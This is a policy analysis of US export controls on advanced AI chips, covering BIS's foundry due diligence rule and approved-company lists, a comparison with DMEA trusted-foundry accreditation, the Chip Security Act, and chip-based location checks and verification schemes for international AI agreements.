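A data-centre chip with a score of only 1,600 is also restricted if its performance density is too high. BIS calculates performance density by dividing the score by the die area in square millimetres, and sets the limit at 5.92. A chip that scores 1,600 on a 250-square-millimetre die has a performance density of 6.4, so it is restricted.

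A foundry cannot easily check either number, so BIS based the presumption on facts that are easier to verify. The foundry always knows which process node it used, and it can work with the packaging company to determine the number of transistors.

### What a foundry must presume

The presumption covers all logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, and any others whose transistors do not lie flat on the wafer. This includes many phone processors and network chips, as well as chips from GlobalFoundries' accredited 12-nanometre process.

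Only foundries and packaging companies have to make the presumption. A distributor that resells finished chips does not. Under the January 2025 text, a foundry or packaging company can overcome the presumption if one of these companies vouches for the chip:

| Who vouches for the chip | What the company must confirm |
|---|---|
| An approved or authorized designer | The chip's performance is below BIS's limits |
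| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries | The finished package has fewer transistors than the limit |
| An approved packaging company | The finished package has fewer transistors than the limit |

The transistor limit is 30 billion. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. BIS gave no higher figure for 2028, which looks like a drafting mistake.

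The limit applies to the whole package, so the company adds up the transistors on every advanced logic die inside. It can estimate the number on each die by multiplying the die's area by the most transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. This usually overestimates the number, so if the result is over the limit, the company can run the design file through standard software to get a closer estimate.

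BIS considers a package below the transistor limit very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip, but a restricted chip could still fall below it. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, the 250-square-millimetre chip described above would have only 25 billion transistors, yet its performance density would make it restricted.

### One chip, two packaging companies

Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs a chip for driver-assistance systems and orders it from TSMC. The company cannot be approved or authorized because its head office is in China, so TSMC cannot rely on the company's datasheet. The die measures 290 square millimetres, and the process fits up to 100 million transistors into each square millimetre, so the estimate is 29 billion transistors.

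TSMC sends the wafers to ASE, a Taiwanese packaging company on BIS's list. ASE puts one die in each package and confirms that the finished chip has about 29 billion transistors. Under the January 2025 text, this overcomes the presumption, and the chips can go to China without a licence for AI chips. Other US restrictions on the designer would still apply.

Suppose instead that the designer wants TSMC to send the wafers to a Chinese packaging company that is not on the list. Even if that company reports the same transistor count and the count is correct, TSMC cannot use it. TSMC has to treat the dies as restricted AI chips and get a licence before it ships them. The same would be true of a die with only 1 billion transistors, because TSMC can use a low count only if a trusted company confirms it.

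The rules are this strict because the designer could secretly plan to put two dies in each package, which would give the finished product 58 billion transistors. ASE would know that the product was over the limit because it would have to join the dies itself, but an unlisted company could join them and report only one die.

The rule would probably have stopped Sophgo's order, or at least forced TSMC to apply for a licence. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have vouched for its own design. An approved packaging company would have seen what it was assembling, but the safeguard still depends on that company's honesty.

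If MediaTek, an approved Taiwanese designer, had designed the driver-assistance chip, TSMC could have accepted MediaTek's statement of the chip's performance. The presumption would not then have depended on which company packaged the chip.

### How companies get onto the lists

BIS started with 33 approved designers and 24 approved packaging companies. The designers include Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Alphabet, as well as defence contractors such as Raytheon and BAE Systems' US subsidiary. The packaging companies include specialists such as Amkor, and TSMC, Samsung, Intel and GlobalFoundries, which run their own foundries.

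None of these companies had to apply. For the packaging list, BIS looked for companies already working on advanced logic chips, left out those headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and vetted the rest with other agencies. The agencies relied on public sources and other information available to the government. BIS does not mention visiting any of the companies' plants beforehand.

New applicants go through a longer process:

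1. The company describes its owners, subsidiaries, joint ventures and links with governments or armed forces, and gives the address of every site.
2. It lists the advanced chips it expects to design, package or test, with their performance and intended uses.
3. It explains how it will keep records, certifies that it will follow the rules, and agrees to let US officials inspect its sites.
4. The End-User Review Committee, made up of several government agencies, considers the company's export record, its business relationships and its ability to prevent misuse. It also considers the export controls of the company's home country and decides whether an inspection is necessary before approval.

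Companies cannot apply if their head office or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an arms embargo. BIS reasons that such companies could be heavily pressured to mislead a foundry. A rejected company may apply again, and the rejection does not create any new licence requirement.

### Authorized designers and their reports

BIS also created a temporary status, "authorized" designer, for firms it had not yet vetted. An authorized designer must have its head office in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that cooperate with the United States on export controls. It cannot have a parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. At first it did not have to apply to BIS, but it had to agree to give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry passes on to BIS.

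Foundries report to BIS every quarter on the restricted chips, and the chips presumed to be restricted, that they make for authorized designers. They give each designer's name and contact details, the product names and the quantity sold. They don't have to file these reports for approved designers.

The foundry also completes a form with 21 questions about the designer. Some cover signs that the company may not be real, such as having no website or using a phone number from another country. Others cover its owners and managers, or signs of an odd deal, such as a customer that pays more than the market price or gives a freight company as the final destination. The foundry must investigate any "yes" answer before going ahead.

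The form might have exposed a simple shell company. Sophgo was an established designer, so its answers to most of the questions about its website and address would have raised no concern, but its Chinese head office would have disqualified it.

### How a company comes off a list

The government can change, suspend or revoke an approval, in whole or in part, and any member of the review committee can propose a removal. BIS does not list specific grounds. A listed company must report any important change in the information it gave, request a new review if its ownership changes, and ask to leave the list if it can no longer meet the requirements.

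A company that loses its approval can still do business, but foundries can no longer rely on its word to overcome the presumption. Unless it still counts as authorized, a designer also loses access to the Advanced Compute Manufacturing licence exception, which lets companies ship restricted chips without individual licences to many private firms that develop, make or store such products.

### Comparison with DMEA accreditation

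| | DMEA accreditation | BIS approval |
|---|---|---|
| What the government certifies | One site's ability to protect chips while it provides named services | A company's reliability as a source of facts about its chips |
| Who decides | DMEA, with a separate agency for security clearances | A committee of several government agencies |
| Evidence | Clearances, ownership, written procedures and custody records | Ownership, export record, planned products and business relationships |
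| Inspection | An audit before accreditation and a review every year | A visit before approval only if the committee wants one, with later visits possible |
| Loss for failure | Trusted military work | The power to vouch for chips, and for designers a licence exception |

BIS approval involves much less scrutiny of how a company works than DMEA accreditation does. An approved packaging company does not need cleared staff or an unbroken record of custody, and nobody has checked whether it could keep a saboteur away from a chip. DMEA accreditation does not establish whether a supplier's other customers are fronts for Huawei.

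BIS also accepts many companies that DMEA's ownership rule excludes. TSMC, Samsung and ASE are all on the packaging list. Without them, BIS would have had few large packaging companies to choose from.

BIS approves whole companies, not individual sites. One entry on the designer list, "Mitsubishi Group", even refers to a family of separate companies. Approving whole companies makes the lists simpler for foundries to use, but it also means BIS gives a company's newest plant the same trust as its best-run one.

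More business is at stake under the BIS scheme, because a packaging company that loses its approval could lose commercial customers whose chips are unrelated to defence or AI.

### Industry's objections and the government's answers

BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments, as export-control law allows, so the rule contains no replies to objections. After BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022, however, companies had asked for clearer guidance on how to check that a chip was below the limits. BIS responded in the rule with fixed thresholds and lists of companies whose statements about a chip a foundry could accept.

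The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade group, submitted comments on 14 March 2025, the deadline. Its submission, SIA (2025), has a separate part with comments and questions on the foundry provisions.

*The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lowered the transistor count that triggers scrutiny and added vetting of chip designers and packaging companies before export. According to the paper, the aims are to classify chips correctly and to give the government direct oversight of those companies.

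BIS argued in the rule that the burden would be small. Only a few foundries can make such chips, and they can report on a much larger number of designers. In addition, most of the foundries' revenue comes from designers in places where companies could qualify as authorized. BIS expected 375 more licence applications a year.

BIS seems to have underestimated the paperwork. It allowed 385 hours for 1,704 submissions connected with the lists, reports and licence exceptions, or about 14 minutes each. A foundry that has to trace a designer's owners and check the designer's managers against government lists will probably need much longer.

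Some critics thought the government was doing too little. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a US House member called on the government to enforce the rule so that chipmakers would properly vet their customers.

### Changes to the rule by December 2026

BIS wrote the rule to work with the AI Diffusion Rule, also from January 2025, which required a licence to send restricted AI chips anywhere in the world. In May 2025 the new administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this left companies unsure which of its provisions still applied.

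The foundry rule remained in place, but BIS postponed one of its deadlines. Authorized designers originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply for full approval. Six days before that date, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026. A designer that applies on the last day keeps its authorized status for 180 days, until 29 June 2027.

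BIS said that companies needed more time to apply and that it needed more time to process applications. It expected the extension to bring 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. It did not respond to the comments from 2025.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made a larger change, which took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) stated in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the new rule. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and requires licences to send restricted AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports.

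In the new rule, BIS keeps the presumption but removes some of the ways to overcome it for chips from designers in places where AI chips need a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and their remaining options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. The Shenzhen company in the example is one of these designers, so it can no longer rely on ASE's confirmation to avoid a licence.

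*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in a Korean technology newspaper, describes a sharp cut in the fast track for chips handled by approved packaging companies. The cut is meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in other countries. But Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies also used the fast track for ordinary foreign customers, so they may lose business.

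The change makes approval less valuable to a packaging company, because its assurances are now accepted for fewer customers. It also moves more of the decision from the packaging company to the government, which can examine a designer when the designer applies for approval or when an exporter requests a licence. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment.

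## Which parts of the model would work for makers of AI chips?

DMEA's custody records, production counts and independent assessors could help a government certify the makers of AI chips, but its rules on ownership and security clearances would exclude most of those makers. Both judgements are inferences from the military scheme, since no government has announced a program to accredit AI chip factories.

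The BIS lists show which companies are approved, but not how many chips a company has made or whether those chips contain a particular security feature.

### What a certificate would have to establish

A government that wants to detect secret stockpiles needs a full declaration, in which the maker reports every chip it produces. Inspecting one chip cannot show whether another is missing from the declaration, so the certifier has to compare quantities, such as wafers started, dies scrapped and finished chips shipped.

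A government may want every chip to contain a feature such as an identity key or a location check. A certifier can test each chip for the feature, but must also find out whether anyone could have copied the key or altered the circuit.

The hardest thing to certify is that a chip has no hidden function, such as a switch that lets an outsider disable it, because no set of tests can cover every signal that might trigger one. Foreign buyers care about this most. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, over alleged back doors in a chip it sold there. Nvidia denied that its chips had any.

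DMEA's scheme is closest to this last aim, but it treats the supplier as a partner that needs protection from spies and disloyal employees. A maker of AI chips might profit from undeclared sales, or its government might order it to hide some production, so a certifier could not rely on records that only the maker controls.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is a US bill meant to stop companies from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced the committee's approval on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to *Chip Security Act*, a page on the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us.

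The bill centres on a "chip security mechanism". An early text from the House Select Committee on China defines the term broadly to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. A draft from the House Rules Committee adds periodic on-site checks as an example.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three ways to track chips under the bill: inspections of facilities, statements by companies, and signals from the chips themselves. A government that relies on signals from a chip has to trust the factory, because the factory or its contractors may have had access to the key that identifies the chip. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre needs little trust in the factory.

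The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

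Nvidia's later actions support Foster on at least the simpler forms of tracking. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a wider program to oversee how customers buy, install and use its technology. The company now requires newer cloud providers outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software covers more than 100,000 of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip most AI developers use. It uses server data and communication delays to estimate whether the GPUs are in authorised places.

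The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026, but its prospects had improved. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach three bills. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to make companies track the advanced AI chips they export or keep checking their stocks of them. The other two bills would restrict sales of the chips and of the machines that make them.

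Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI security advocacy group, saw up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

Certifying factories would do little about the smuggling that prompted the bill. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Those chips could have come from a trustworthy factory with perfect records and been diverted after the sale. A factory certificate would help against smuggling mainly if the chips left the factory with a reliable way to identify them later.

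### Why a location check depends on the maker

A location check based on signals can work as follows:

1. During production, the maker gives each chip a secret key and keeps a matching public key.
2. After the sale, a server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature with the public key and measures how long the reply took.

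A signal in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the delay sets a limit on the chip's distance from the server:

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out all of mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

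The smuggler can, however, use a copied key. If someone at the factory kept a copy of a chip's secret key, a cheap computer in Singapore could answer for that chip while it is in Shenzhen, and both the delay and the signature would look right. The certifier has to examine how the maker creates keys and who can access them, because no later test of the chip can reveal a copy.

The maker also keeps power over a chip after selling it, because it can usually change the chip's firmware (the basic software that controls the hardware). A maker that wanted to disable the location check, or was under government pressure to do so, could send out an update. DMEA's suppliers already keep records of which version of a design is approved and who changed it. An AI chip certifier could require the same controls for firmware, as well as independent approval before the maker signs an update.

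### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

Researchers have proposed using chips to check a wider range of promises about AI. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a way to verify limits on training large models. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and inspectors would later examine a sample of chips. The method also needs a register of who owns the chips, because a developer could otherwise train a model on chips that inspectors did not know about.

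*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a separate processor to monitor an AI chip and check whether its owner is following agreed rules. A secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. The design would be open so that outsiders could look for hidden functions. The rules could be changed after manufacture.

Relying on a single feature would be risky if one state made the chips and another had to trust them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent verification methods. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programs. If the chipmaker secretly weakened the built-in features, another method might still expose a violation. The researchers note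 that developers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of these technologies.

None of the three proposals is modeled on DMEA accreditation. They focus on what a chip or an inspector could check once the chip is in use, while accreditation focuses on who handled the chip before then. The two approaches are complementary, because a monitoring feature can be no more reliable than the process used to produce it.

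### From a design to a server

A certifier of Nvidia's B200 would have to examine two large dies, which together contain 208 billion transistors, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which one of the three bills would keep out of China for at least 18 months.

| Stage | Main companies | Evidence a certifier could seek |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, using software mainly from three suppliers: Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens | Design files, a list of licensed circuits and a log of changes |
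| Masks | TSMC, mostly in its own mask shops | Records that link each mask to the approved design, and a count of mask sets |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC | Wafers started, scrapped and shipped, with the time of each step |
| Memory | Three large makers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Number of stacks sold to each customer |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with some work at a few specialists such as ASE and Amkor | Dies and memory stacks received, and packages completed |
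| Testing | A few specialists, such as King Yuan Electronics and ASE | Chips passed and failed, and proof that failed chips were destroyed |
| Key loading | Nvidia controls the process | The list of public keys and the records of the equipment that creates or loads the secret ones |
| Server assembly | A dozen or more manufacturers, including Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron | Chip serial numbers matched to servers and buyers |

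Some of this evidence is hard to interpret. For instance, before TSMC makes masks, it adjusts the shapes in the design to allow for the way light bends around them, so the mask data never match Nvidia's file exactly. A certifier would need to repeat the adjustments or trust the software and staff that made them.

Coleman's panel rated the danger of tampering highest in design, packaging, testing and configuration, which includes key loading. A certifier that wanted to protect a security feature would start with those stages, while one that wanted to count chips would start with wafer fabrication, because one company fabricates nearly all the leading AI chips designed outside China.

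### Could a factory hide some of its chips?

A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of those in a B200. If 70 percent of the dies work, a factory would need about 480 wafers to supply 10,000 undeclared chips with two dies each. For a factory that starts 20,000 wafers a month, that is 2.4 percent of one month's production. Assessors who compared the number of wafers started with the number shipped should notice a gap of that size.

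The factory could instead declare every wafer and lie about how many dies worked. If the true yield were 70 percent and the factory reported 68 percent, it would hide 24,000 good dies in a month, enough for 12,000 chips. Yields vary naturally by more than two percentage points, so the false figure might not raise suspicion.

The other suppliers make this fraud harder. Those 12,000 chips would need 96,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only three large companies make: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. If they reported their sales, the certifier could compare the memory delivered with the chips declared. For the fraud to work, the packaging company would also have to package the extra dies without recording them.

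So a certifier can use imperfect figures from each factory, as long as the figures come from companies that would find it hard to agree on the same lie. This is an inference from how the supply chain works, and nobody has published a trial on real production data. The method would be weaker if one company made, packaged and tested the chips, or if one government could put pressure on all the companies.

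### What the military scheme could contribute

The best reason to think accreditation could work for AI chips is that few factories make them. DMEA accredits 83 sites, and many of them serve customers with little in common. A certifier could cover most AI chip wafer production outside China by working with TSMC and a few smaller producers. Packaging and testing would add sites, but BIS approved only 24 packaging companies when it started its list.

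The number grows quickly after that, as servers go from a dozen or more assemblers to cloud companies, resellers and private data centres around the world. DMEA's chain of custody ends with a military customer that wants to keep its chips, whereas some buyers of AI chips want to pass them on secretly. A certifier could follow a chip as far as the server factory, but tracking it beyond that point would require another method.

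Resident assessors would suit the large factories. DMEA reviews accreditations every year, which may be enough for a supplier that makes a few thousand military chips. At a 70 percent yield, a factory that starts 20,000 wafers a month for the B200 could make enough dies for about five million chips between reviews. Assessors who worked there permanently could choose wafers at random, watch workers destroy failed dies, and investigate a delay while staff still remembered the cause. The panel's praise for assessors who work alongside military suppliers somewhat supports this idea, though those assessors were not there to catch a hostile manufacturer.

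Permanent assessors could also become too friendly with the company or learn secrets valuable to its competitors. Rotating them between sites would reduce the first danger but increase the second.

The certifier would need little new data, since the RAMP pilot drew mostly on records that companies already keep. But companies were reluctant to share those records even for three designs, and TSMC's records are much more valuable than those of an old military factory.

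Assessors could examine the records inside the factory and take away only the totals. TSMC could then show how many wafers it started without revealing its machine settings. But the totals alone would be of little use for detecting tampering, because an assessor would need to see the settings to know whether a batch had received unusual treatment.

### The rules that would exclude TSMC

DMEA's rules on ownership and location would exclude TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung, ASE and Foxconn. Of the main makers of the B200 and its memory, only Nvidia and Micron are American, and Micron makes much of its memory in Asia.

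These rules serve little purpose for AI chips sold to ordinary companies. DMEA needs them because military designs contain secrets that only cleared people may see. A commercial AI chip contains trade secrets, but TSMC already knows them. The certifier needs accurate records and factory access from TSMC, and employees can provide both without an American clearance. BIS has already taken this view in its own scheme by approving TSMC, Samsung and ASE as packaging companies.

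A looser scheme would still need to vet people who handle identity keys or approve firmware. The chipmaker's home government could check their backgrounds, and assessors from several allied countries could inspect the site. Taiwan and South Korea want continued access to American technology and customers, which gives them a reason to cooperate.

One commercial precedent is Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, which Coleman listed among the standards that could inform the Defense Department's work. Independent laboratories do the evaluations, and governments that belong to a recognition agreement accept one another's certificates up to a certain level. For smart-card chips, evaluators also inspect the sites that develop and make them, including some of TSMC's. Foreign assessors can therefore inspect security at a Taiwanese chip factory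 without the factory having to join the American clearance system.

Smart-card certification is a limited precedent for AI chips. Smart-card makers seek certification because banks and governments demand it, and they normally have no reason to hide cards. Common Criteria evaluators look for poor security rather than missing wafers.

The ownership rule was meant to reduce the risk that a government would order a company on its territory to deceive foreign assessors, so dropping the rule also means accepting that risk. American clearances would not remove it in Taiwan or South Korea, because the host government would still control the site. Comparing records across several countries probably offers better protection, since Taiwan's government cannot easily change the memory sales that a company in South Korea or the United States reports.

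### Why a regulator has more power than a buyer

The Defense Department has struggled to get what it wants from chipmakers because it buys so little. Its GlobalFoundries contract averages $310 million a year, about a quarter of one percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025.

Combining the orders of many military programs would still not create enough volume for modern chip development. The National Academies committee found that even an increase from 10,000 to 100,000 chips would be too small, since a single development cycle can cost up to $1 billion. At that price and the higher volume, development alone would add $10,000 to the cost of each chip.

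The National Academies committee used AI to show how the Department's security rules had held the military back. To build its own AI supercomputer, the Department would have had to start around 2018, when companies were spending billions of dollars on such projects. The committee wrote that those rules would have limited the Department to 90-nanometre chips. The trusted foundry probably offered somewhat newer processes by then, but none close to what a competitive AI chip needed.

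A regulator can press companies to certify their chips without buying any, by refusing to let them sell uncertified ones. A company then has to weigh the cost of certification against the loss of a whole market. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips in China in one recent quarter, according to Faisal. That is almost eight times what the Defense Department pays GlobalFoundries in an average year, even though the US government already bars Nvidia from selling its best products in China.

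A regulator can also offer rewards. The early text of the Chip Security Act from the House Select Committee on China suggests that security mechanisms could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. For Nvidia, faster approval of a large foreign order could be worth far more than it would cost to host assessors.

Nvidia's decision to require tracking software abroad may be an example of this power. The company made the decision while Congress was considering a law that would require tracking, and three days before Huang faced the Senate. But Nvidia was also under investigation over its dealings in Asia, and might have tightened its rules without the bill.

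Companies can resist regulation. Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million on lobbying against an earlier export bill, which Congress dropped from the previous year's defence package. A foundry with few competitors could also argue that strict certification would delay the chips that American AI companies depend on. Closing the market to TSMC would do enormous damage to Nvidia, so a regulator could credibly threaten only smaller penalties, such as delaying approval for one factory or product.

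Control over market access gives the United States little leverage over companies that have already lost that access, such as Huawei, which designs AI chips for Chinese customers and relies on Chinese factories to make them. A US certificate would be useless to these companies. US certification could therefore cover most of the world's advanced AI chips but miss the ones that most worry the US government.

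### Could rival states trust the same certificate?

DMEA works for one government, and its suppliers and customers accept that. An AI agreement between the United States and China would need a certifier that both trusted, because neither would accept a certificate from the other's defence department.

*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Beijing objected in July 2026 to the proposal to add the three chip bills to the defence bill. A location check that Washington uses to enforce export controls looks to Beijing like a tool against Chinese companies, however accurate it is. Beijing might accept the same feature as part of an agreement that also let Chinese inspectors check American chips.

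Nuclear inspections show that a body outside any one government can do this kind of work. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count nuclear material and compare it with what a state has declared. The state may reject individual inspectors, but it accepts inspections as part of its agreement with the agency. Counting wafers and memory stacks would be similar, although chips are easier to hide than nuclear material because they give off no radiation.

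A hidden function would be much harder to find by joint inspection. Each side could take chips at random from a finished batch and examine them in its own laboratory. But a single microscope working at the speed Puschner and colleagues achieved on their 28-nanometre chip would take more than six years to photograph the two dies of one B200. The transistors in a B200 are also much smaller than any in that study. Even if the images were good enough, Nvidia would have to give a foreign laboratory its design file for comparison.

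Both sides could avoid most of these problems by inspecting only a small security chip. Petrie and colleagues propose a chip, separate from the AI processor, that holds the identity key and checks the rules. This chip does not need the newest manufacturing process. If it measured five square millimetres and came from a 28-nanometre factory, one microscope could photograph it in about eight days. If its design were open, Nvidia would not have to reveal anything about its processor.

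The Trusted Foundry Program could contribute most directly by supplying the security chip, though this is an inference and no government has proposed such an arrangement. Accredited foundries already make chips with the older processes such a chip would use, keep records of every mask and wafer, and are used to audits. A US-only scheme could order the chip from one of them and have TSMC or another packager join it to the processor. An agreement with China would require assessors from both countries to supervise the production line.

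The AI processor must also stop working if someone removes the security chip or replaces it with a fake. That depends on circuits inside the processor, which TSMC makes and rival states cannot easily inspect. A buyer would have years to look for a way around those circuits.
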